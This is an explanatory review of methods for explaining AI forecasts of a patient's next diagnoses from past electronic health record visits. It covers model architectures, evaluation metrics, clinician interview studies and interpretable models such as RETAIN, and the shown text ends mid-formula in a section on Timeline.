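# Explaining AI forecasts of future diagnoses through a patient's past visits

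## How a model forecasts diagnoses from past visits

An electronic health record is a hospital or clinic's dated file of the diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and test results that staff entered at each contact with a patient. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks on large collections of these records to forecast what staff will enter next. The most common form of the task is next-visit diagnosis prediction, in which a model uses the records of a patient's past visits to rank the diagnoses likely to appear at the next one. A good forecast could prompt an earlier test or a referral.

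The model outputs only a list of conditions with a number beside each. A doctor who sees heart failure near the top cannot tell from the number whether the forecast is based on a kidney diagnosis from two years ago, last month's breathlessness, or something with little medical meaning, such as how often the patient comes in. Explanation methods are meant to connect the forecast to the patient's history. Judging them requires some knowledge of what goes into the model and how the model processes it.

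### The record as a list of visits

A visit is one recorded contact with a hospital or clinic. Researchers usually reduce it to a set of diagnosis codes, which are standard labels for conditions, mostly from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Some models also use medications, procedures or test results. In *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) write the history up to visit *t* as H_t = (V_1, …, V_t), where each V_j is a set of diagnoses from a fixed vocabulary. The model predicts the next set, V_{t+1}. Visits are ordered by time, but the codes within a visit are unordered because the record dates them only to the day.

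Take an invented patient with three visits, for whom a model forecasts heart failure at the fourth. With a vocabulary of just five codes, each visit becomes a row of zeros and ones:

| | Diabetes | Hypertension | Chronic kidney disease | Breathlessness | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A zero means only that nobody entered the code that day. Diabetes and chronic kidney disease seldom go away, so the zeros under them at visit 3 probably mean that the staff were dealing with something else, not that the patient had recovered.

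Real vocabularies are far larger. In *Doctor AI*, an early and much-copied model, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2015) started from vectors with almost 40,000 positions. The ninth revision of the ICD splits pulmonary tuberculosis alone into 70 subcategories, so for the forecasts they grouped the codes into 1,183 diagnosis categories and 595 medication categories. Since nearly every position in such a vector is zero, the model first compresses it into a shorter list of ordinary numbers, called an embedding. Related conditions end up with similar embeddings. For example, the embedding for hypertension is close to the one for obesity and farther from the one for pneumonia.

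The table also leaves out the time between visits. In their 2025 systematic review, *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, Hama and colleagues point out that some patients return within a week and others after months or years, and that this gap may indicate how fast a disease is progressing. Doctor AI added the time since the previous visit to each input.

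The amount of history per patient varies widely between datasets. Choi and colleagues used records from 263,706 primary-care patients in California, who averaged 54.61 visits each. Many later papers use MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public collections of US hospital records. Zhang and colleagues report averages of 2.60 visits per patient in MIMIC-III and 5.15 in MIMIC-IV. Because one visit must serve as the target, the average MIMIC-III patient has fewer than two visits of history. This limits what tests on MIMIC-III can show about a method's ability to trace a forecast through a long record.

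*Medical world models* (2026), a review of models that simulate how patients change over time, warns that event records reflect coding practice, access to care and clinicians' habits as well as the course of disease. A model trained on these records therefore forecasts what staff will write down, which often but not always matches what the patient will have.

### Carrying a summary from visit to visit

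Doctor AI is a recurrent neural network that processes one visit at a time and keeps a running summary of the patient as a list of up to 2,000 numbers. For the invented patient, it starts with an empty summary and updates it with visits 1, 2 and 3 in turn. A final layer converts the last summary into a score for every code in the vocabulary. During training, an algorithm compares these scores with the codes that staff recorded at the next visit and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error.

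The particular design, a gated recurrent unit, controls each update with two "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

z_i = σ(W_z x_i + U_z h_{i−1} + b_z)

r_i = σ(W_r x_i + U_r h_{i−1} + b_r)

h_i = z_i ∘ h_{i−1} + (1 − z_i) ∘ h̃_i

Here x_i is the input from the current visit and h_{i−1} is the summary from the previous visit. The W, U and b terms are the numbers that training adjusts, σ maps any value into the range from 0 to 1, and ∘ multiplies two lists position by position. The network computes a draft summary, h̃_i, from the new visit and the old summary. The reset gate, r_i, sets how much of the old summary enters that draft, and the update gate, z_i, sets how much of the old summary is kept unchanged.

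Suppose one position in the summary rises with kidney disease and is 0.9 after visit 2. At visit 3, which has no kidney code, the draft value is 0.2 and the update gate is 0.7, so the new value is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The kidney diagnosis still influences the forecast, but less strongly. However, 0.69 alone doesn't show that most of it came from visit 2, and a real network blends thousands of such values. The basic difficulty in explaining a recurrent model is that it forecasts from a summary that doesn't record what each visit contributed.

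In *ReLMem*, Meng, Dai and colleagues (2026) return to this design, giving a large language model a fixed-size patient memory that it rewrites at each visit without going back to earlier records. On a medication-prediction task, this cut the stored history by 97.1% while accuracy stayed close to that of the same model with the full record. They also test the method on next-visit diagnosis. They acknowledge that whatever an update drops is unavailable to every later update, and that such losses can add up over a long record.

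### Comparing all events at once

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, does not squeeze the past into one running summary. It keeps a separate vector for each event and lets every event draw directly on the others. The invented patient has six recorded events, two per visit. For each of them the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one event with the keys of all the events it may draw on, which gives a score for each pair, and then rescales the scores so that they sum to one. These are the attention weights. The event's new vector is the average of the value vectors under those weights. In the usual notation, with *d* the length of the key vectors:

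Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For breathlessness at visit 3, the weights might be 0.35 on the kidney disease from visit 2, 0.20 on the hypertension coded the same day, 0.15 on the hypertension from visit 1, and 0.10 each on the two diabetes codes and on breathlessness itself. Information from the kidney diagnosis thus reaches the breathlessness code in one step, however many visits lie between them. The model then repeats this weighting over several layers, each working on the mixtures the previous layer produced. Researchers have argued for years over whether to treat the weights as an explanation.

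Attention alone does not account for time, so designers have to add time information. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, trained a transformer called RAVEN on the records of 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. They give all codes from one visit the same time stamp, which is the time since the patient's first visit. The model processes each code using only information from that visit and earlier ones. A separator after each visit carries the date of the next visit, and at that point the model computes a probability for each of 42,337 possible diagnoses, medications, test results and other entries. Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TEDDY*, a model for children's records, mark time by the child's age in days instead.

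Of the 84 studies in Hama's review, which covers work up to May 2023, 47 used recurrent networks and 22 used transformers. The review rates 59 of the studies at high risk of bias, and only 7 tested whether their model worked in other settings or populations.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually evaluate next-visit prediction with Recall@k, the fraction of the codes recorded at the next visit that are among the k codes the model ranks highest.

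Suppose the model ranks the codes for the invented patient's fourth visit in this order: hypertension, heart failure, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breathlessness. The visit then records heart failure and chronic kidney disease. The top two contain one of the two recorded codes, so Recall@2 is 1/2. The top four contain both, so Recall@4 is 1. The two wrong guesses in the top four don't lower the score. Choi and colleagues justify the measure by comparing it to differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the most likely conditions before narrowing them down.

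Recall@k also gives the same credit for a repeated diagnosis as for a new one. A program that only listed the patient's four earlier codes would score 1/2 at Recall@4, because it would find the kidney disease but miss the heart failure, the one forecast a doctor might have wanted. In Doctor AI's results for diagnoses, listing each patient's most frequent earlier codes reached a Recall@30 of 71.68%, compared with 79.58% for the best version of Doctor AI and 60.76% for a logistic regression that used up to five past visits.

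Recall figures from different datasets are not comparable. Zhang and colleagues report a Recall@30 of 46.04% on MIMIC-III for CARing, their 2026 language model. This is far below Doctor AI's figure, but their patients have much shorter histories and their diagnosis catalogue is finer, with 3,874 entries. Comparisons within their paper are more informative. On the same data, RETAIN, a recurrent model from 2016, scores 40.12%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose language model not trained for the task, scores 42.57%. On MIMIC-IV, CARing scores 46.52%, RETAIN 38.91% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 39.71%. CARing therefore improves on the ten-year-old RETAIN by about six to eight points, though the real gain may be smaller because Zhang and colleagues ran the older models at a small fixed size. Even with CARing, more than half of the recorded diagnoses fall outside the top 30 predictions.

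Two of the 2026 models address the repetition problem. Gao and colleagues reduce the training reward for correctly predicting a code each time that code has already appeared in the patient's record. With their standard setting of 0.5, hypertension at visit 4 would count for 0.25 after two earlier appearances, while a first heart failure code would count in full. The average gain in forecasting new disease was small. Neeley and colleagues score each condition only at its first appearance. They also make the forecast before any of that day's codes are available to the model, because codes from the same visit help predict one another.

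### Next visit, coming years, next few minutes

Papers on "clinical prediction" cover tasks whose results a clinician could use in quite different ways. Next-visit prediction covers the whole diagnosis list at once and has no fixed horizon, since the next visit may come in a week or in two years.

Long-term risk models predict whether a patient will develop a particular disease within a set period. Researchers usually score them with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease above a randomly chosen patient who does not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a first heart failure diagnosis, RAVEN reaches 0.857 over two years and 0.821 over five. Gao and colleagues left out patients who already had the condition and those who developed it within a year of the forecast, which makes the test harder and more useful. TEDDY's forecasts are less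 accurate the further they are from the diagnosis. Across 797 childhood conditions, its median AUC is 0.761 in the month before the first recorded diagnosis, 0.675 at six to twelve months and 0.597 beyond two years. The same networks can often serve both tasks, and explanations in both draw on the patient's history of visits.

Unlike next-visit prediction, bedside deterioration alerts use vital signs and other measurements from a single stay to predict what will happen in the next minutes or hours. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined an alarm for a cardiac arrest within the next few minutes, and the emergency staff imagined a score that ranked arriving patients by urgency. Nobody in the study looked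 at a forecast of next year's diagnoses. Much of the evidence about what clinicians want from explanations comes from settings like these, and applying it to next-visit prediction requires a justification that method papers seldom give.

In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018), an influential Google study, the models used the entire record, including years of earlier notes, but forecast outcomes of the current hospital stay and its aftermath: death in hospital, length of stay, readmission within 30 days, and the diagnoses staff would code at discharge.

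### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, such as 0.5 for the invented patient's kidney disease and 0.3 for the breathlessness. A rule is an if-then statement that covers a group of patients, such as "if kidney disease and later breathlessness, then high risk of heart failure". A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the record that would have led to a different prediction. For example, heart failure would have dropped out of the top ten without the kidney code at visit 2.

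Explanations, including attributions, can be built-in or post hoc. A built-in explanation consists of quantities the model uses to reach its prediction, while a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training.

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) described a trade-off that makes it appealing to build the explanation into the model. Recurrent networks were accurate but opaque, while traditional models such as logistic regression were easier to interpret but less accurate. Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN to be both accurate and interpretable by using weights on visits and on the codes within them.

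Rajkomar and colleagues demonstrate attribution on a real patient's timeline. Twenty-four hours after admission, their model put the risk of death in hospital at 19.9%, compared with 9.3% from a conventional score, and the patient died ten days after admission. Out of 175,639 data points, the attribution highlighted notes about cancerous and infected fluid around the lungs, the antibiotics given, and a nursing assessment of high risk for pressure ulcers. A clinician can check each of these against the chart. However, the team used models trained separately on different kinds of data, such as notes and nursing charts, for the demonstration, so it does not show how a single model uses the whole record.

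### Two meanings of "false negative"

In most of this literature, a false negative is a patient who develops the condition but whom the model did not flag because the predicted risk stayed below the alert threshold. Rajkomar and colleagues use the term this way when they warn that false-negative predictions can miss clinically important events.

Some papers use the same words for a missing entry, which is a condition that the patient had but the record does not show. The invented patient's hypertension at visit 2 is probably a missing entry, since the code appears at visits 1 and 3. That error arose when somebody filled in the record, so the model did not cause it.

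Missing entries also distort the count of missed cases. Gao and colleagues caution that the documented onset of a disease is only a proxy for its true onset and may lag behind it. The breathlessness at visit 3 could already have been undiagnosed heart failure. A model that ranked heart failure first for that visit would have been right about the patient but scored as wrong. If nobody ever recorded the diagnosis, a model that gave the patient a low risk would count as correct.

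## What clinicians ask an explanation to do

The usual reason given for connecting a forecast to past visits is that clinicians need the connection. This combines three claims: that clinicians want reasons with a forecast, that they want the patient's history among those reasons, and that they want each reason tied to a particular visit. Surveys and interviews going back to 1981 support the first claim. A smaller set of interview studies, mostly from acute hospital care, supports the second. The third rests on a handful of remarks, although some come from settings closer to next-visit prediction.

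### Reasons as well as answers

Physicians wanted computers to explain their advice long before deep learning. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about consultation systems, programs meant to advise a doctor as a specialist colleague would. Of the 146, 85 had registered for a 1980 course on medical computing at Stanford University, and the other 61 were Stanford-affiliated physicians who had not. They rated 15 statements about what such a program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions scored highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth, at −0.45.

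This ranking does not show that physicians would accept less accuracy in return for explanations, because the low-rated statement was that a program should never be wrong, and none of the 15 statements covered ordinary accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would accept a program as good as a human expert, as long as it could justify its advice. They also expected physicians to reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. The survey couldn't test that prediction, because respondents didn't have to choose between an accurate program and one that explained its advice.

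Still, the ratings varied little between groups of physicians, and the ranking of the statements stayed the same when half the course participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. The main weakness is the sample, because all the physicians came from the area around one medical centre and only 41% of those contacted outside the course replied.

The physicians in 1981 rated an imagined program. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed real explanations to 39 clinicians at two US academic health systems: 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who did not give a role. The forecasts came from a recurrent network, trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, that predicts whether a patient on an ordinary ward will die or go to intensive care within 24 hours.

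Brown and colleagues made five synthetic cases by altering the records of real patients whom the model had placed at high risk. For each case, participants studied a table of the patient's measurements over time and ranked the five features they thought best indicated danger. They then saw, in random order, an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule that each explained the same forecast. They could revise their ranking after each explanation. They also rated, from −2 to +2, whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model, whether it had increased their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself.

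| Average response | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model (−2 to +2) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model (−2 to +2) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation (−2 to +2) | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

All three types scored above neutral, and attributions did best on every measure. Their lead was small, at 0.17 to 0.23 points on the three ratings after Brown and colleagues adjusted for the case, the order of presentation and differences between participants. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. The written comments favored attributions more clearly, with 15 of 24 comments on attributions positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and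 5 of 25 on rules. Most participants (30 of 39) wanted to see only the few most important features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation together.

Physicians considered explanations more important than nurses did. Before the cases, physicians rated their importance at 1.5 on average and nurses at 1.0. Afterwards the physicians' average had risen to 1.89, a statistically significant increase, while the nurses' average was still 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that physicians use explanations to reason through a diagnosis or treatment plan, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols that an explanation would not change. If they are right, the physicians' ratings are probably the better guide for forecasts of future diagnoses, because acting on such a forecast usually means ordering a test or making a referral.

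Clinicians in the study liked explanations and felt they understood the model better with them. The study doesn't show whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions, because no group worked without explanations and all five cases were high-risk patients.

Clinicians can also distrust the kind of explanation they prefer. For *Clinicians’ Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, oncology, obstetrics and surgery, and showed each of them the same three kinds of explanation on a simple made-up example. As in the American study, most preferred the attribution because they could take it in at a glance. But one called it almost "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether things were really that simple. About half said without being asked that they wanted to know about the model's background,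 such as the data behind it and how its developers had validated it. Three of the eight who discussed trust said it would come automatically once a device had been tested, certified and approved, as with laboratory equipment.

### Checking a forecast and defending a decision

The interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues are more useful for learning what clinicians would do with the reasons. In both imagined situations, the software contradicted the clinician's judgment. The alarm warned of a cardiac arrest the clinician had not suspected, and the urgency score was high for a patient who seemed generally well. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered how the clinician would check the alert, what they already did with surprising alerts, and what else they would want to know.

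The interviewees saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. If a doctor orders a heart ultrasound for the invented patient from the previous section only because a model ranked heart failure second, the doctor has little to tell the patient or the colleague who performs the scan. "You had a kidney diagnosis last year and now you are short of breath" is a reason that both can understand and, if necessary, dispute.

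Röber and colleagues report that one of the Dutch clinicians said a doctor can trust a device and still have to answer for the decision, which is uncomfortable "when it's not your own thought". Certification might show whether the device is trustworthy, but the doctor would still need their own reason for the decision.

Tonekaboni and colleagues sorted what they heard into five classes of explanation:

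- The features that drove the prediction, both for this patient and across patients. Clinicians wanted to compare these with their own assessment, especially where they disagreed with the model.
- Similar patients. The interviewees saw some value in these for working out a diagnosis, but not under the time pressure of intensive care or an emergency department. They also pointed out that patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.
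- The model's certainty. Many worried about alarm fatigue, and they suggested showing an alert only when the model was very certain.
- The changes over time that led to the prediction. In intensive care, clinicians wanted to see which change in the patient's state was responsible.
- A transparent model, such as a decision tree, that works through the evidence roughly as a clinician would. One senior intensive-care clinician wanted to know the equation and its weights, but not if that meant too much detail.

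The interviewees also wanted to know what the model had left out, for example that it "did not use specific history" or lacked information about some aspect of the patient. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it underperformed.

This request is hard to meet for forecasts from past visits, and attribution scores on the recorded visits do not meet it. Suppose a cardiologist at another hospital examined the invented patient last year and found a healthy heart. The model never received that record, so no attribution can include it. A doctor who knows about the appointment could discount the forecast, but only if the display shows which records the model had.

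### Reading a finding against the patient's past

The best reason to include a patient's history in an explanation is that the same finding can mean different things in different patients. A nurse interviewed for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) gave the example of a fast heart rate, which is outside the standard range but normal for someone with a heart transplant. An explanation that lists only "fast heart rate" omits the transplant, which a clinician needs to know about to interpret the finding.

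The most direct statement that clinicians want predictions explained through a patient's past comes from interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues. They report that clinicians considered "patient trajectories that are influential in driving model predictions" an important part of an explanation. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because they don't report how many clinicians held this view. They often do so for other views (for instance, three clinicians from intensive care and one from the emergency department asked for the variables behind a decision). Their appendix of representative quotations also contains nothing about explaining a prediction through the patient's past.

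The interviewers also asked, as one of their prepared questions, whether it would help to see the part of the patient's "measurements and history" that had influenced the model most. Some interviewees may simply have agreed, which is weaker evidence than asking for it themselves. A "trajectory" in intensive care also mostly means the current stay, not earlier visits.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) provides better evidence because its participants had specific displays to criticise. In three focus groups, 21 nurses and physicians from paediatric critical care at a Pittsburgh hospital reviewed five prototype displays for a model that predicts death in hospital 24 hours ahead. Each display showed how much the patient's features raised or lowered the predicted risk, next to a table of the original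 values and a plot of test results and vital signs over time.

The participants relied heavily on the table and the plot. One feature in the model was whether creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen more than 0.35 above the patient's lowest value. To interpret this feature, they wanted the exact rise, the current value and the lowest value. They used the plot to spot measurement errors and to work out what was normal for that patient. They also suggested that the model should use baselines specific to the patient's age or to the individual.

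They also asked for the predicted risk over time, which the prototypes did not show. A patient whose risk had been high for several days might worry them less than one whose risk was lower but had recently gone up. They wanted to know about treatment too. For example, a low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, is less alarming if the patient was sedated at the time.

Nurses and physicians differed here too. Nurses preferred a simple, fixed display that showed them when to intervene or helped them justify calling a physician. Physicians preferred to explore the data and used explanations to decide which patients needed attention first. A full timeline of past visits would probably suit physicians better than nurses. One of the researchers recruited this convenience sample through professional contacts.

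The transplant example comes from a study in which Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant at two hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. All 17 were already using CONCERN, a tool that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. It draws on nurses' records, including how often they write notes and take vital signs, since nurses tend to document more when they are worried. It marks each patient green, yellow or red, and clicking the colour opens a page with the main factors and the patient's risk over the course of the stay.

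One physician wanted to know how far back the tool's input went: "Are they looking at one note? Are they looking at three notes?" Another wanted to see the vital sign that was changing the score. A third said the score was only one more piece of information and they did not need a detailed account of how it was produced. Schwartz and colleagues infer that the detail clinicians need depends on how heavily they rely on the tool. One physician expected to rely on it more during night shifts, when they know the patients less well. Similarly, explanations through past visits could help a doctor meeting a patient for the first time more than one who has treated that patient for ten years.

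Some of these requests may reflect poor staff training more than a gap in the design. CONCERN's page already showed the factors behind each score, but the hospitals introduced the tool during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was little chance to train staff in person. The interviewees also knew that the interviewer belonged to the team behind the tool. The physician's question was about nursing notes, in a tool for predicting deterioration in hospital. It shows an interest in the time span of the input, but it is not quite a request for earlier visits.

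Outside acute care, the evidence is more about how clinicians think than what they want from a model. In interviews for *CHORAL* (2026), a system that supports mental-health follow-up, one clinician described first asking whether a change is "different from how this patient usually is". Another first looked at whether the patient was getting better, getting worse or only fluctuating briefly. Some of the clinicians in Toronto wanted a model to reason roughly as they do. If clinicians in follow-up care want the same, an explanation should start from the patient's own past. That inference is reasonable, but the interviewees described their own reasoning and did not judge explanations of a forecast.

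The Dutch interviews are a partial counterexample. They included clinicians from general practice, where long records are normal, but Röber and colleagues do not list the patient's history among the things clinicians asked for. The interviews lasted only half an hour and used a simple example, so the subject may not have come up. One interviewee did object that a counterfactual draws attention to hypothetical patients and away from the actual one.

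### From history to particular visits

A display can include a patient's history without tying the forecast to particular visits. For example, it could show that the patient has had kidney disease and high blood pressure, with a score for each. The most relevant evidence that clinicians would find this insufficient comes from *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024), which describes interviews in which a panel of clinicians worked through a dashboard for the risk of chronic kidney disease. The dashboard listed factors behind a patient's risk score, including diagnosis codes.

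The clinicians wanted to know when the patient had received a diagnosis, whether the condition was current and what had changed over time. One asked about the patient's past episodes of abdominal pain. They also asked for the measurements behind the codes, such as the blood pressure reading of a patient with a hypertension code. If an explanation for the invented patient reads "chronic kidney disease, 0.5", the doctor cannot tell whether the diagnosis is from last month or ten years ago, or whether later tests have cast doubt on it.

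However, clinicians could get most of those answers from the medical record. A program could look up the date of each listed diagnosis and print it beside the score. A method that assigns scores to visits is needed only to show how much each visit contributed to the forecast. The panel's questions are therefore good evidence for putting dates on the reasons, but weaker evidence for scoring each visit.

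*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) makes the stronger claim that clinicians do not rely on abstract feature weights and need to verify that the model's logic fits the patient's history. The paper bases this on pilot use. It presents AICare, a system tested with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, where doctors see the same patients repeatedly. To support this kind of checking, AICare plots the predicted risk across the patient's visits and lets the user open the evidence behind each risk factor. Of the statements in this section, this claim is the closest to what developers of visit-based explanations say clinicians need, but it is the developers' own summary of the feedback, and they offer it as the reason for their design.

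The experiment by Brown and colleagues came close to testing the value of dates. Their attributions scored each measurement at each point in time, so an explanation could highlight the oxygen a patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission. But every participant saw the times, and participants ranked features rather than moments. The favourable ratings could therefore be due to the scores, the times or the familiar format. Brown and colleagues also note that earlier studies comparing types of explanation with clinicians had all used data from a single point in time, so those studies could not have tested the value of dates either.

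A fairly simple direct test would be to show physicians the same heart failure forecast with three different explanations: a score for each condition, those scores with dates added, and a separate score for each visit. If the dated version did as well as the one with visit scores, physicians would mostly be asking for a better link to the record, which is much easier to provide than a faithful account of how the model used each visit.

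Such a test would also have to take place in outpatient clinics, because most of the evidence comes from hospital care. Tonekaboni, Barda, Schwartz, Brown and their colleagues all studied predictions for patients in acute care, over periods from a few minutes to about a day. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review by Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), also covers only hospital settings. Tonekaboni and colleagues caution that their classes of explanation need further evaluation before anyone applies them to outpatient care.

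Some of the intensive-care findings may well carry over. A doctor has to justify a referral to a patient, as an intensive-care physician has to justify an intervention to a colleague, and clinicians need to know what is normal for a patient at least as much when the record spans years. Other findings are less likely to carry over. Intensive-care staff can see a heart rate climb on a continuous curve, but an outpatient record may consist of three visits at irregular intervals with a few codes each, so there may be no clear trend to show. Intensive-care clinicians also had little use for similar patients or counterfactuals because they had to act at once, whereas a doctor considering a two-year forecast can spend an afternoon on it.

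## Models built to show which visits they used

One way to give clinicians reasons for a forecast is to design a model that computes it from a few quantities a doctor can read, so that those quantities are the explanation. This design is meant to avoid a weakness of post hoc explanations, in which a separate method scores a finished model's inputs. Such a method gives a second, simpler account of what the model does, and that account can be wrong. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, go further and argue that any simple explanation of a complex model is inherently unfaithful to it.

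These models explain a forecast only if the quantities they show determine it. RETAIN keeps the last step of its calculation simple enough to split into one number per diagnosis. SHy, a model from 2025, computes its forecast from a few small patterns of diagnoses picked out of the record. In both designs, what the doctor sees does not fully match what determines the forecast.

### RETAIN: a weighted sum that can be taken apart

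In Doctor AI, each visit disappears into a running summary. For RETAIN, Choi and colleagues gave the recurrent networks a different job. The networks only compute weights, and the visits enter the forecast through a weighted sum. For a single disease such as heart failure, the calculation has five steps:

1. The model adds up the embeddings of the codes in each visit *j* to get a visit embedding, v_j.
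2. A recurrent network processes the visits from the latest to the earliest and gives each one a score. The model rescales the scores so that they sum to one, which yields one weight per visit, α_j.
3. A second recurrent network, also running backwards, gives each visit a list of weights between −1 and 1, β_j, with one weight for each position in the embedding. All codes in a visit share this list.
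4. The model multiplies each visit embedding by both kinds of weight and adds up the results: c = Σ α_j (β_j ∘ v_j).
5. It multiplies c by a list of output weights for the disease, w, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability.

Choi and colleagues chose the reverse order partly to imitate a doctor who works back from the present. It also lets the networks give an old kidney diagnosis more or less weight depending on the visits that followed it. If the networks ran forwards, the first visit would get the same score and β list no matter what happened later.

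Once the two recurrent networks have produced α and β, steps 4 and 5 only multiply and add until the final conversion. With those weights held fixed, the total splits exactly into the constant and one contribution for each code *k* at each visit *j*:

contribution = α_j × w · (β_j ∘ e_k)

Here e_k is the code's embedding, and the dot means multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results. The table shows this calculation for the invented patient's heart failure forecast, with embeddings of only two numbers and w = (2, 1).

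| Visit | α | β | Code | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0) | Diabetes | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0) | Hypertension | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | Diabetes | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) | Chronic kidney disease | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | Hypertension | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.5 | (0.2, 0.8) | Breathlessness | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 |

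For the kidney disease, the calculation is 0.4 × (2 × 0.5 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.50. The six contributions add up to 1.08. Adding the constant of −2.08 gives −1, which corresponds to a risk of about 27%.

Hypertension contributes three times as much at visit 3 as at visit 1, although the code and its embedding are the same. A per-visit explanation shows this difference, while a list of conditions would not. The visit weights alone can mislead. In the table, visit 3 has the largest weight, but visit 2 contributes more to the forecast (0.60 against 0.42) because the kidney code matters more for heart failure than anything recorded at visit 3. Choi and colleagues say that the largest α identifies the most influential visits, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but not always true.

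The kidney code's contribution of 0.50 also doesn't measure the effect of deleting the code. The formula holds α and β fixed, and with those weights, deleting the code would lower the risk from 27% to 18%. But the two recurrent networks would run again on the shorter record and produce new weights. If the visit weights changed to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, for instance, the risk would fall only to 21%. The contributions describe the last part of the calculation exactly, but they don't show how the networks arrived at the weights.

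RETAIN's accuracy made the design attractive. Choi and colleagues tested it on 3,884 primary-care patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 similar patients who did not, using the codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis. RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.8705, almost the same as an ordinary recurrent network (0.8706) and well above logistic regression (0.7900). A version with visit weights but no β lists reached 0.8717, so the β lists did not improve the forecast, but they were useful for separating the codes within a visit.

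The evidence that the explanations made sense came from one patient in the test set, who had a series of skin problems, then an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and then heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the prediction and the heart codes a lot. When Choi and colleagues fed in the visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%, so the model was using the order of events. When they instead added two drugs for irregular heartbeat, it fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They suggest that the proper medication can lower a patient's risk, but the model learned only which records tend to precede heart failure. It could not tell a drug's effect from other differences between patients who do and do not receive it.

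### What Dipole and Timeline changed

Ma, You and colleagues (2017) designed Dipole to make better forecasts from long histories. They ran one recurrent network forwards through the visits and another backwards, joined the two summaries at each visit, and put a single attention weight on each joined summary. On two sets of US insurance claims, the best versions of Dipole ranked 46.5% and 48.1% of the next visit's code categories highly enough to count as correct, compared with 43.7% and 46.7% for RETAIN.

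The explanations got worse in exchange. Dipole weights each visit but not the codes in it. Each visit's summary already mixes in information from other visits, so a high weight on a summary does not mean that the visit itself mattered. The latest summary also enters the forecast directly, without a weight.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how hard the weights are to interpret. For a patient with five past visits, Dipole produced four weights: 0.24, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.38. The network applies them to its summaries at visits 1 to 4, but Ma and colleagues assign them to visits 2 to 5 because they treat the summary at each visit as an estimate of the next visit. They therefore assign the largest weight to visit 5, when staff first recorded diabetes, which fits the correct forecast of diabetes at visit 6. The network, however, applied that weight to its summary at visit 4, when the only disease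 on record was hypertension.

Timeline addressed the time between visits. RETAIN can take dates as an extra input to its recurrent networks, which raised its AUC by just 0.003, but the explanation doesn't show what the dates did. In 2018, Bai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time*, gave every code *c* its own curve for how fast its influence fades:

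δ(c, Δt) = S(θ_c − μ_c Δt)

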